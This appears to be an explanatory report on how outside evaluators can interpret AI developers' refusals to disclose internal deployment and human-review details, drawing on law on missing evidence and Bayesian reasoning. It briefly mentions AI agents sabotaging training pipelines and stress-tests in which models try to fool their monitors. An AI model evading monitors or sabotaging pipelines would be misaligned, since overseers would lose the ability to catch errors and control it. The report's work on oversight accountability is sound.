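# How to evaluate AI developers who withhold details of deployment and oversight

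## What do AI developers withhold, and who asks for it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable AI systems. They sell access to these systems and also use them internally, where AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write code, run experiments and help build the next generation of models. Researchers, regulators and customers can't easily see how safely a company does this, so they rely mostly on what it tells them, and companies often withhold details. People who evaluate AI developers have much less precedent for interpreting missing evidence than courts and financial auditors do.

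*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking what proportion of the changes to a company's training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method. The training pipeline is the chain of code, data and settings that produces a new model. The paper's reason for asking is that AI systems do more and more of the work, and an unnoticed error or act of sabotage could carry over into later models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that, as of November 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

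Some published figures on the review of AI agents' work come from the search for misbehaving agents, so they don't show how many of the changes to a company's training pipeline people read. From OpenAI's reporting, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions were escalated for review. For Anthropic, they start from statements that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read 0.0001% or less. A company could have an engineer read every change to its training pipeline and still report a figure this small, since much of what agents do may never become a change to the pipeline.

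Suppose an evaluator (anyone who judges a developer's safety practices from outside) asks a developer the pipeline question, and the developer replies that it does not discuss its internal engineering. Much of the difficulty in dealing with this gap in the evaluator's information is saying what kind of gap it is.

### Details of deployment and oversight

Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Under that definition, a model no longer counts once it goes on sale, even if the company still uses it to write training code. Charnock and colleagues define the term by the task, and include any model whose work materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. The wider sense is more useful to someone interested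 in oversight, so this report uses "internal deployment" to mean a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, whether or not they are on sale. "Oversight" means the people, monitoring systems and rules by which a developer watches and limits what those AI systems do.

Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer could disclose into four categories. The table gives some of their example questions, slightly shortened.

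| Category | Example questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models relate to the ones on sale? How do they score on public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? What share of the computing spent on running models internally goes to them? |
| Usage | For which kinds of task does the developer use them? Do they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? |
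| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls are in place? How has the developer stress-tested them, for instance by trying to get a model to fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the developer prohibit? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? Which concerning behaviours does the developer monitor, and what does it plan to do on seeing one? |

Answering every question would burden companies, so Charnock and colleagues prioritise four that they think offer a lot of benefit for little burden or risk. These cover concerning behaviours and planned responses, the mitigations in place, how internal models' capabilities differ in broad terms from those of public models, and the pipeline. They value the pipeline question as an indicator of what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the oversight gap, the difference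 between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

They want companies to be asked for the figure but are unsure whether the public should see it. They write that disclosing it would burden a company very little, but that it might raise safety concerns and could belong in private summaries to regulators.

Outsiders know less than developers about all four categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an "information asymmetry" in which developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this private. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. On training data in particular, the report observes that companies have legitimate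 reasons for withholding details (intellectual property, competition, security), but that withholding them can also hide bad practice. An evaluator cannot tell from the silence alone which explanation applies.

AI developers disclose more than they did a few years ago, but unevenly. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies report "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics" on how much of their research they have handed over to AI.

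### How an answer can be missing

A developer withholds information when it has the information but doesn't share it, even though somebody asked for it or developers normally publish it. A lot of missing information doesn't fit that definition.

A developer that doesn't disclose something nobody asked about is withholding it only if developers customarily disclose it. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers of frontier models routinely publish scores on certain coding and research benchmarks at release, so a company that left them out would be withholding them even if nobody had asked. They find no standard procedure for reporting on internal deployment, so an evaluator who wants to know what share of pipeline changes humans review should ask.

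A company may also have no record to disclose. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how people handle pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) from AI agents and from humans within the same software projects. Many of the agents' requests get no visible review, and when reviews aren't documented, nobody can trace the human oversight afterwards. For example, if two engineers review a change by talking it through at a desk, the review won't appear in the log. A developer without these records isn't withholding a figure, because it has none to give, but its failure to keep records is still relevant to judging its oversight.

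A developer may also have the records and still not know the answer, because nobody has done the counting or run the test. Among the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, listing the permissions a company gives its AI systems is fairly easy, while establishing how effective its past oversight has been takes more work than any other oversight measure. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. If an evaluator asked either company how often its reviewers miss things, the company might truthfully reply that it does not know. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Information Flow* (2024) points out that developers may also lack information about how their customers use a system. In none of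 these cases is the developer withholding what it knows, but if it simply declines to comment, an evaluator cannot tell ignorance from refusal.

A developer may also answer only in general terms. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer look at all proposed code changes. That answers part of the "how" in the pipeline question but doesn't say what share of the work humans do. A general answer counts as withholding when the developer has the finer detail and the evaluator asked for it.

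A company can define and count this detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) does so for open-source AI projects, defining the review rate as the share of changes with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. That rate may not be enough on its own, since the paper also reports that only 3–7% of changes from accounts that use automation to submit in bulk drew any line-by-line comment from a human. A formal approval can be a careful reading or just a click, which is presumably why Charnock and colleagues ask about the method as well as the share.

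Developers may redact information from a published report even when the evaluator has seen it. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, based on internal data and staff interviews. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of giving others a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Pistillo and colleagues went further, writing that most of the decisive evidence was missing from the published version and that a planned check on how much computing power goes to safety fell out of scope midway. METR's staff had read the redacted material. Anthropic withheld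 it from everyone else who read the report, so how much a regulator or a member of the public knew could depend on what the company had shown them separately.

Outright refusal is the central case of withholding, and a request that the developer lets lapse without reply comes to the same thing.

Destroyed information doesn't fit the definition well, because the developer no longer has it. If the developer had a duty to preserve the evidence, lawyers call destroying it spoliation, and courts have separate rules for it. A company that routinely deletes old logs it has no duty to preserve is more like one that never kept them.

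A developer can also give a misleading answer. "Every change to our training pipeline goes through review" might be true of a company where the reviewer is nearly always another AI system. If the developer knows how often humans do the review and says only this, it is both withholding that figure and creating a false belief, which is worse than withholding alone and harder to spot. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to internal systems can hardly verify a report of this kind. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published statements leave a written record that regulators can later hold against them. That depends on someone eventually getting enough access to compare the record with the practice.

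### Who is asking

NTIA distinguishes information that developers release, such as published reports, from information that others obtain through access to developers' systems. Evaluators differ mainly in their power to obtain the second kind.

Public scorecards grade AI developers against one another on a list of criteria. The organizations that produce them can read what developers publish and send them questions, but can't compel answers. If a developer doesn't answer the pipeline question, the organization can apply pressure only through what it prints in the scorecard.

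An outside assessor can demand whatever its agreement with the developer provides, but the developer chooses whether to sign one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes how METR analysed company data over about 11 weeks for its report on Anthropic's pace. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies supply access and usage credits. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of things like customer data and some details of model architecture. An assessor on those terms might be able to look up the review share directly.

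Regulators can require disclosure without the developer's consent, but only where the law gives them that power. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential quarterly summaries. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to describe how they use a model, including in developing and overseeing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal deployment a developer must disclose. A developer could therefore file a proper quarterly summary without mentioning how many pipeline changes a person reads.

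Buyers have no investigative powers, but they can make an answer a condition of the contract or walk away. How much leverage this gives them depends on whether a comparable supplier would answer. Buyers also tend to ask about their own use. NTIA gives the example of an employer that wants to know whether the data behind a hiring tool resembles its own applicants. Buyers are less concerned with the supplier's training pipeline, although a fault there could affect the product.

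### Five things an evaluator can do with the gap

A scorecard might have ten questions worth a point each, including what share of pipeline changes a human expert reviews. The developer that would not disclose that share could answer the other nine questions and earn seven points.

The evaluator can mark the item "unknown" and grade the developer on the rest, which gives seven out of nine, or 78%. The refusal then doesn't affect the grade, and the evaluator makes no claim about how much review takes place.

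Under a no-credit rule, the evaluator scores the undisclosed practice as if it did not exist. The developer gets seven out of ten, the same score it would have got by admitting that no human reviews anything. The zero for human review does not mean the evaluator found that there is none.

An adverse inference is an evaluator's factual claim that the withheld answer would probably have counted against the developer, for example by showing that the human share is low or the review perfunctory. The evaluator's confidence can range from a slight shift of opinion to near certainty, and the evaluator may be wrong.

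Treating the burden of proof as unmet requires a specific claim and a rule about who loses if the evidence does not settle it. Suppose the developer wants a regulator or a buyer to accept that its training pipeline is under effective human oversight, and has to prove it. If the developer withholds the review share and no other evidence makes up for it, the claim fails, though the evaluator need not conclude that oversight is poor. The developer might still succeed with other evidence, such as a test in which an assessor plants faulty changes and counts how many the reviewers catch. If a regulator instead had to prove the oversight inadequate, the developer would win when the same evidence was missing.

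A penalty is a response to the refusal itself. A regulator with the authority might fine the company, a scorecard's publisher might deduct a point on top of giving a zero, and a buyer might cancel an order. None of them has to judge how much review takes place.

The differences are clearest if the developer relents a year later and proves that experts had carefully reviewed 95% of changes all along. The evaluator who left the question open records the answer, and the one who gave no credit adds the point, so both now score the developer eight out of ten. The evaluator who drew an adverse inference was wrong about the facts and has to withdraw it. If the developer had failed to meet a burden of proof, it can make its claim again with better evidence. A penalty for refusing to answer can remain, since the developer did refuse.

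## When do courts hold missing evidence against a party?

Courts have decided cases in which one side withholds evidence for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie*, heard by the English Court of King's Bench in 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to ask what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh the jewel, and gave back only the empty socket. The boy sued the goldsmith. Because the goldsmith hadn't produced the stones, several people in the trade told the court what a jewel of the best quality that fitted the socket would be worth. The Chief Justice directed the jury to award that much unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was worth less, and the jury awarded the full amount.

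The direction was a presumption, a conclusion that a rule requires unless the other side disproves it. The goldsmith could have defeated it by producing an inferior jewel. The jury also had some evidence, since the boy had shown that the shop took the stones, and the socket indicated their size. As an estimate, though, the award was probably too high, because most stones aren't of the finest quality. Hiding them suggested that they were worth more than three halfpence, but hardly that they were the best in the trade. The direction makes more sense as a way to stop a goldsmith from profiting by hiding what he had taken.

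English lawyers still rely on the case. *Strange but true* (Regan, 2015) mentions phone hacking, professional negligence and injury claims among the areas the case affects. The Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* connects it with the duty of candour, under which judges expect public authorities to be open about the relevant facts.

Evidence can be missing because a party destroyed it, withheld it, or didn't call a witness who knows the facts. When an AI developer refuses to tell an evaluator how much of its training pipeline people review, it is usually withholding evidence. But judges have explained their reasoning most fully in cases about destroyed records and absent witnesses.

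### Destroyed records

US federal courts handle lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form on 1 December 2015. A judge applies the rule in steps and may stop at any of them. Suppose a customer sues an AI developer over damage caused by faulty code, and the logs recording who reviewed the code have disappeared.

The judge first asks whether the developer had a duty to keep the logs. Grimm (2015), a judge who helped to draft the rule, points out that the rule doesn't create this duty. It comes from older case law and begins when a party is in litigation or can reasonably foresee it. If the developer deleted the logs after 90 days under an ordinary policy, before anyone had complained, the inquiry ends. Once the customer's lawyer has threatened to sue, the developer has to suspend its routine deletion. Breaking some other record-keeping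 requirement doesn't prove that the developer owed this duty. But Joseph (2015) observes in *Rule 37(e)* that if a party knew of such a requirement and usually followed it, a court may take the lapse as a sign of intent.

The developer must also have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the logs, and it must be impossible to restore or replace them through further discovery, the stage before trial at which each side obtains evidence from the other and from third parties. The steps needn't be perfect. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) describes a court that excused a company for losing a computer's browsing history in a routine replacement of the machine. Logs aren't lost if a cloud provider still has a copy. Joseph notes that, oddly, a party that tries but fails to destroy every electronic copy therefore faces no measures under Rule 37(e), although the judge may have other powers to punish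 it.

If the logs really are lost, the judge considers whether the loss caused prejudice, meaning harm to the customer's ability to present its case. If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. The judge might let the customer tell the jury about the missing logs, or stop the developer from claiming that an engineer approved the code. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes a case in which a court barred a party from testifying about what a missing stretch of video had shown. Prejudice can be hard to assess when nobody can read the lost material, and the rule lets the judge decide which side has to prove it.

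The judge may presume that the logs were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the developer, but only after a finding that the developer intended to deprive the customer of the logs' use in the litigation. Deliberate deletion isn't enough, since a manager might wipe the logs to save storage costs rather than to keep them from the customer.

Lawyers disagree about whether prejudice matters once a judge has found intent. In *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025), the Eastern District of New York treated intent as a step to consider regardless of prejudice. In *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, Allman (2024) thinks some prejudice is still necessary, because losing an irrelevant record harms nobody. Allman, a former corporate general counsel, had advocated the change to the rule.

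People rarely admit to destroying evidence deliberately, so judges usually infer intent from circumstances such as the timing of a deletion, the method, and what the party kept. In one case that Allman discusses, a company made no effort to preserve its employees' phone data until at least seven months after issuing instructions to preserve evidence, and the court could find no convincing explanation except bad faith. In another, the judge found no intent because he or she thought it just as likely that whoever approved a deletion hadn't been paying attention.

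Before 2015, some federal courts would draw an adverse inference from carelessness. In the leading case, Residential Funding Corp. v. DeGeorge Financial Corp. (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that negligence could be enough. According to Joseph, four other appeals courts had taken that view in at least some circumstances. The committee that drafted the new rule rejected that view. It reasoned in its explanatory note that someone who destroys evidence to prevent its use probably does so because the evidence is unfavourable, but that even gross negligence doesn't support the same conclusion. A careless party hasn't chosen which evidence to lose, so if a developer's logging system fails because nobody maintained it, records of careful reviews disappear along with records of perfunctory ones.

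The committee's reasoning is convincing about what a particular lost record contained. It doesn't rule out the more general suspicion that a developer that keeps poor review logs may also do poor reviews. That could well be true, but an evaluator who believes it needs some reason to think the two kinds of carelessness occur together.

The older approach also had a rationale unrelated to what the lost record contained. Joseph quotes a 2013 decision in which the Second Circuit said that sanctions for spoliation are meant to deter it, to put the risk of a wrong judgment on the party that created the risk, and to restore the other side to its earlier position. Under the new rule, when a party loses evidence through carelessness, judges must pursue those aims through measures that cure prejudice.

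The change covers only electronic records, so carelessness can still count heavily against a party when the evidence is physical. Joseph recalls a claim against General Motors in which the plaintiff had destroyed the car at the centre of the case, perhaps only through negligence, before the company could test it. The appeals court thought dismissal was justified because General Motors could no longer defend itself properly, and the court didn't need to decide what the car would have shown.

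In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit settled how strong the proof of intent has to be. Richard Hoffer claimed that police in Yonkers, New York, used excessive force when they arrested him in 2016. An officer testified that he used his taser twice, that every use generates a video, and that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she heard a second officer, who was holding a USB drive, tell the first officer, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did." Hoffer's lawyer asked the trial judge to tell the jurors they could infer that the missing video was bad for the police. The judge refused, and the jury found for the officers.

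Some judges had required "clear and convincing" evidence of intent. One did so in *Charlestown Capital Advisors LLC v. Acero Junction Inc* (2020), ordering measures to cure the prejudice from lost electronic records but refusing to end the case. The Second Circuit chose the lower standard used in most civil cases, the preponderance of the evidence, under which intent must be more likely than not. The judges saw less at stake in a jury instruction than in a deportation, for example. They added that intent to deprive is already hard to prove, that the drafters could have written in a higher standard, and that a stricter test might undermine the "prophylactic and punitive purposes" of the inference.

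Hoffer still lost. The Second Circuit recounted that the trial judge wasn't convinced the first video had ever existed, because the taser's log showed only one use during the arrest. Officers had also openly testified that there were two videos, which would have been strange if they were hiding one. The appeals court held that the judge was entitled to discount the girlfriend's account. An AI developer that declines to comment may likewise have no figure to hide.

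### Evidence that a party keeps back

A judge can order a party to hand over evidence it still has. If the party disobeys, US federal judges can treat disputed facts as proved against it, bar its defences or enter judgment for the other side. Private arbitrators generally can't enforce an order for documents themselves, so they rely more on drawing inferences against a party that withholds them.

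Many arbitrators in international business disputes follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence. Under Article 9 of the 2020 edition, they may infer that a document would be adverse to a party's interests if the party fails to produce it "without satisfactory explanation". The party must either have failed to object to a request in time or have disobeyed the arbitrators' order. The same rule applies to testimony and other relevant evidence.

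The request must identify a document, or a narrow and specific category of documents, and explain why the material is relevant and why the other side probably has it. A request for an AI developer's records of human review of the training pipeline last quarter might meet this standard, but a demand for everything the developer knows about oversight would not. The recipient can object, for instance because the search would be unreasonably burdensome, and the arbitrators then decide whether the objection is valid.

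Like these arbitrators, the publisher of a public scorecard can't compel an answer. But parties to an arbitration have agreed to take part under rules they can read beforehand, and someone neutral decides on their objections. A developer that receives a questionnaire has usually agreed to nothing, and the evaluator who sent it also decides whether the developer's excuse is acceptable.

### Witnesses who don't appear

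English judges often start from Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority (1998), a claim over brain damage at birth in which a doctor didn't give evidence. The Court of Appeal held that a judge may draw an adverse inference from the absence or silence of a witness who might be expected to have important evidence on an issue. The inference can strengthen the other side's evidence on that issue or weaken the evidence of the party that should have called the witness.

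The court set two conditions for drawing the inference. The side that wants it must already have produced some evidence on the point, however weak, so that there is a case to answer. The judge also cannot draw the inference if satisfied with the reason for the witness's absence. A credible but less than satisfactory reason may still weaken the inference or cancel it.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), Lord Leggatt warned against creating a technical code for when to hold missing evidence against a party. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with qualifications in computing, applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail between 2011 and 2015 and got none. He claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers who could explain how recruitment generally worked but not why he had been rejected. It didn't call any of the recruiters who had rejected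 him. Mr Efobi argued that the employment tribunal should have held their absence against the company.

Lord Leggatt thought that deciding what to make of an absent witness ought to be "just a matter of ordinary rationality". He listed some things that a tribunal would naturally consider:

- whether the witness was available
- what relevant evidence one could reasonably expect the witness to give
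- what other evidence there was on the same points
- how much those points mattered in the case as a whole

He added that these considerations affect one another and that nobody could reduce them to a set of legal rules.

Lord Leggatt also required the person asking for an inference to say exactly what it is. Mr Efobi's lawyers proposed two: that the successful applicants were of a different race from him, and that the recruiters knew his race when they rejected him. On the first, he saw no reason to think that Royal Mail had kept numerous recruiters away in order to hide anything. A company can't reasonably be expected to call witnesses in case they happen to remember something that helps its opponent. On the second, Mr Efobi had given his country of birth on the application forms, but the tribunal had found no reason to believe that anyone sifting through thousands of applications looked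 at it. The possibility that a recruiter would have admitted to looking didn't justify assuming that one had.

British discrimination law requires the claimant first to show facts from which a tribunal could conclude, if there were no other explanation, that discrimination took place. Only then does the burden of proof shift to the employer, who must prove that there was none. Even with both inferences, Mr Efobi would have shown only that the people who got the jobs were of a different race from him and that the recruiters knew his race, which wouldn't have been enough to shift the burden. Lord Leggatt agreed that if Mr Efobi had shifted it by other means, the recruiters' absence might have put Royal Mail in difficulty.

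Lord Leggatt's demand for a precise inference could be useful to evaluators too. If a developer won't disclose the share of changes that humans review, "its oversight is bad" is too vague an inference to test. It could mean that people review few of the changes, that they approve changes without reading them, or that the company has never measured the share. Different evidence would support each of these, and a refusal might be a reason to believe one but not the others.

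### Silence in criminal and civil cases

In Griffin v. California (1965), the US Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the prosecutor and the judge had both told the jury that it could hold the defendant's failure to testify against him. Other evidence placed him with the victim in the alley where her body was found, so he could presumably have said something about what happened. The Court's main reason was that inviting the jury to use his silence penalized him for exercising his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

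The same court allowed the inference outside criminal trials in Baxter v. Palmigiano (1976). Officials at a Rhode Island prison accused an inmate of inciting a disturbance. They told him he could stay silent but that they would hold it against him. He said nothing, and they put him in segregation for 30 days. The justices held that the Constitution doesn't forbid adverse inferences against parties to civil cases who refuse to testify in response to evidence against them. They also noted that the prison couldn't have punished the inmate for his silence alone, because its rules required substantial evidence.

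England and Wales have gone further than the US in criminal cases. Under section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a jury may draw whatever inferences "appear proper" when a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he didn't mention to the police. This applies only if he could reasonably have been expected to mention the fact when they questioned him under caution or charged him. If he first gives an alibi in court, for example, the jury may infer that he made it up. The police warn suspects of this before questioning them, and the Act bars courts from convicting anyone on such an inference alone.

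A developer that ignores a scorecard's questions is more like a party to a civil case than like the defendant in Griffin, because it faces no threat of prison and US courts have long held that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. But the prison officials in Baxter had warned the inmate about the consequences of his silence and had other evidence of what he had done, whereas a scorecard's publisher might have given no warning and have no other evidence.

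### Truth or punishment

Courts can use an adverse inference to work out what missing evidence would have shown or to punish the party that hid it, and judges have defended it on both grounds. *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes one court that told jurors they could consider a loss of evidence. The court said this instruction "is not a punishment", only an explanation of the jurors' power to find facts. The Second Circuit describes the inference's purposes as partly punitive, as Hoffer's case showed.

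In *Missing Evidence*, the evidence law scholar Dale Nance (1991) used the problem of missing evidence to ask how far the rules of evidence serve the search for truth and how far they serve other concerns. He leaned towards truth without ruling the others out. In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico (2004) argues that trials are part of how the legal system influences everyday behaviour, and that they should not be judged only by how well they uncover what happened. If he is right, it may be worth accepting a less accurate verdict occasionally if doing so improves conduct outside the courtroom.

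In *Evidentiary Foul Play*, Nance came to think that courts should use adverse inferences far less. He considers them ambiguous and liable to prejudice a jury. His main complaint is that they make jurors, who are supposed to decide the facts, help police how the parties behaved before trial. In *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, Nance (2010) would leave that policing to judges, who can order a party to pay money or bar it from contesting an issue.

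The two aims call for different conditions. If the aim is to find the truth, a refusal matters when the party would have been more likely to refuse with bad evidence than with good. That depends on whether the party knew what the evidence contained and whether it had another motive for keeping quiet, but not on whether it was wrong to refuse. A developer with no duty to answer a scorecard might still reveal something by refusing.

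For someone who wants to punish, the contents of the evidence matter much less. What counts is whether the party broke a duty that it knew about, and how badly. A company that shreds harmless files in defiance of a court order deserves a sanction even if everyone later learns that the files were harmless. If the company tries to destroy evidence and fails, the court can simply read what survives, but the attempt may still deserve punishment. (Joseph adds that the attempt is also evidence, since it suggests that the party had something to hide.)

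The intent-to-deprive test in Rule 37(e)(2) happens to suit both purposes, inferring what a lost record contained and penalising misconduct. Somebody who destroys a record to keep it from an opponent probably thought it was damaging, and has also done something wrong. A court might reasonably penalise careless loss to encourage better record-keeping, but such a loss is poor evidence of what the record contained.

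Nance's preference for separate penalties applies to AI evaluators, although his worry about judges and juries doesn't fully apply, since the publisher of a scorecard usually does both jobs. A court's finding mainly affects the parties to the case, whereas people may use a scorecard to choose a supplier or write a law. If a publisher punishes a developer for refusing to answer by reporting that it has little human review, those readers are misled whenever the review is in fact good. A deduction labeled as a penalty for not answering puts similar pressure on the developer without misleading anyone.

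### Shared conditions and the range of consequences

Five conditions recur in these cases and rules. The table applies them to the question about human review of the training pipeline.

| Condition | What a court considers | What an evaluator could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the party have the evidence, or could it have kept or obtained it? | Does the developer record how many changes people review? |
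| Duty or fair request | Did the party have to preserve or produce the evidence, or did somebody clearly ask for it? | Did the evaluator request this figure and allow time for a reply? |
| Relevance | Would the evidence help to settle a disputed point? | Would the figure change the assessment of the developer's oversight? |
| No good reason | Has the party explained its failure satisfactorily? | Has the developer given a specific and believable reason? |
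| Some other evidence | Does anything else point the same way? | Do incidents, staff accounts or partial figures also suggest that review is thin? |

Courts don't always insist on all five, and they apply them flexibly. For example, a party can be found to control records that somebody else holds. Joseph describes a company that split in two during bankruptcy. One half took on the liability for a lawsuit, and the other took the documents. The half being sued argued that it didn't have the documents, but the court held that it controlled them, partly because an agreement gave it access. A developer whose logs sit on a cloud provider's servers would also struggle to argue that it doesn't have them.

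Good reasons for withholding evidence include legal privilege, the right to keep things like a lawyer's advice confidential. A judge can sometimes inspect documents in private to check whether privilege applies.

The need for other evidence depends on the court's aim. In Wisniewski, Baxter and the 1994 Act, requiring it prevents silence alone from proving a case. Under Rule 37(e), a judge who finds that a party intended to deprive another of evidence can end the case without deciding the underlying dispute. The aim is then mostly punishment, so the usual reasons for requiring corroboration are weaker.

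When a court holds missing evidence against a party, the consequence may be slight. The judge in Hoffer's case refused the instruction but let his lawyer mention the absent video in closing arguments. A judge can go further and allow, but not require, the jury to infer that the evidence was unfavourable. Allman reports that the judge did this in an antitrust case over the Google Play app store, after Google had failed to preserve internal chats, because the judge didn't want the lost chats to decide the whole case. Even a permissive instruction matters, since jurors hear it from the judge and not just from the other side's lawyer.

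More severe measures take the question away from the jury. A judge can order the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, treat a disputed fact as established, or stop a party from raising a defence. The judge can also impose fines and legal costs. In GN Netcom v. Plantronics, a senior executive deleted a large number of emails and urged colleagues to do the same. The court fined the company $3 million, made it pay legal costs, and told the jury it could presume the emails would have helped the other side.

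The most severe consequence is losing the case. *Amended Rule 37(e)* cites a lawsuit against a metal fibre company that had deceived both its opponent and the court. The judge concluded that an adverse inference wouldn't be punishment enough and entered a default judgment on liability.

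## How much does a refusal tell an evaluator?

To tell readers how good a developer's oversight is, an evaluator has to estimate what the withheld details would show. A judge doesn't have to estimate what destroyed evidence would have shown before entering judgment against the party that destroyed it. The evaluator can use Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating probabilities on new evidence. This requires three estimates: how common weak oversight is among developers of this kind, how often developers with weak oversight refuse to answer, and how often developers with good oversight refuse.

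Suppose an evaluator asks 100 developers what share of the changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Thirty of the developers have weak oversight, and 27 of those (90%) refuse to answer. Of the 70 with good oversight, 42 (60%) also refuse, perhaps because their lawyers advise against discussing internal engineering. In total, 69 developers refuse, and 27 of them have weak oversight. If the evaluator knows only that a developer refused, the probability that its oversight is weak is therefore about 39%. It was 30% before the refusal, so the refusal raised it by about nine percentage points.

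If only 10% of the well-run developers refuse, seven join the 27, and the probability of weak oversight rises to 27 in 34, or 79%. If 90% of them refuse, 63 join the 27, and the probability is 27 in 90, which is the 30% the evaluator started with.

In symbols, let W stand for weak oversight, G for good oversight and R for a refusal. P(R | W) is the probability that a developer refuses if its oversight is weak. Then

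$$P(W \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(R \mid W)\,P(W) + P(R \mid G)\,P(G)}$$

and the first version of the example comes out as

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

Developers with weak oversight behave the same way in all three versions. A company with something to hide would refuse in each of them, including the one where the evaluator learns nothing from a refusal, so this alone doesn't show that a company that refused probably has something to hide. How strongly a refusal supports that conclusion depends on how often well-run developers also refuse.

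The same rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(W \mid R)}{P(G \mid R)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(R \mid W)}{P(R \mid G)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a developer with weak oversight is to refuse as one with good oversight. It is 1.5, 9 and 1 in the three versions. The starting odds of weak oversight are 3 to 7, so a refusal makes weak oversight more likely than not only if the ratio is above about 2.3. Since 27 developers with weak oversight refuse, fewer than 27 of the 70 with good oversight can refuse for the ratio to be that high.

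The starting estimate matters too, as the table shows.

| Probability of weak oversight before the refusal | After a refusal with likelihood ratio 1 | With ratio 1.5 | With ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 39% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 90% |

Even a refusal that is strong evidence of a problem doesn't settle whether there is one if the evaluator had little reason for suspicion beforehand. That is one argument for the courts' habit of asking for other evidence before drawing conclusions from a refusal. Two evaluators who start with different estimates can also disagree about the same refusal without either making a mistake, so each should publish their starting estimate along with their conclusion.

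An answer is also evidence. When 60% of well-run developers refuse, 31 of the 100 answer, and only three of those have weak oversight. An answer lowers the probability of weak oversight to about 10% before the evaluator has read it. So when refusals are common, an answer can be much more informative than a refusal.

Oversight can fall anywhere between weak and good, and nobody has counted how often well-run AI developers refuse questions like this one. An evaluator has to guess the rate, and should probably use a range. An evaluator who guesses that 30% to 60% of well-run developers would refuse gets a probability of weak oversight that runs from 56% down to 39%, which doesn't settle whether weak oversight is more likely than not.

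### How the request changes the refusal rate

An evaluator can make a refusal more informative by removing the developer's innocent reasons for refusing.

An evaluator can learn more from a refusal by asking a precise question. A busy, well-run company might ignore a request to "describe your oversight" because it can't tell how much work a satisfactory answer would take. When Charnock and colleagues ask what share of internal computing goes to internally deployed models, they name the units and ask for an average over the month before publication. A developer can't easily claim to misunderstand that question, and answering it takes a limited amount of work.

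Even a good company may refuse to answer a precise question if the answer would reveal something it has cause to protect. Charnock and colleagues accept that how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and suggest high-level summaries instead of detailed figures. For the pipeline question, an evaluator could ask whether human experts review more than half of the changes, between a tenth and a half, or less than a tenth. This defines the quantity exactly but asks for only a rough value, so a well-run developer has less reason to refuse.

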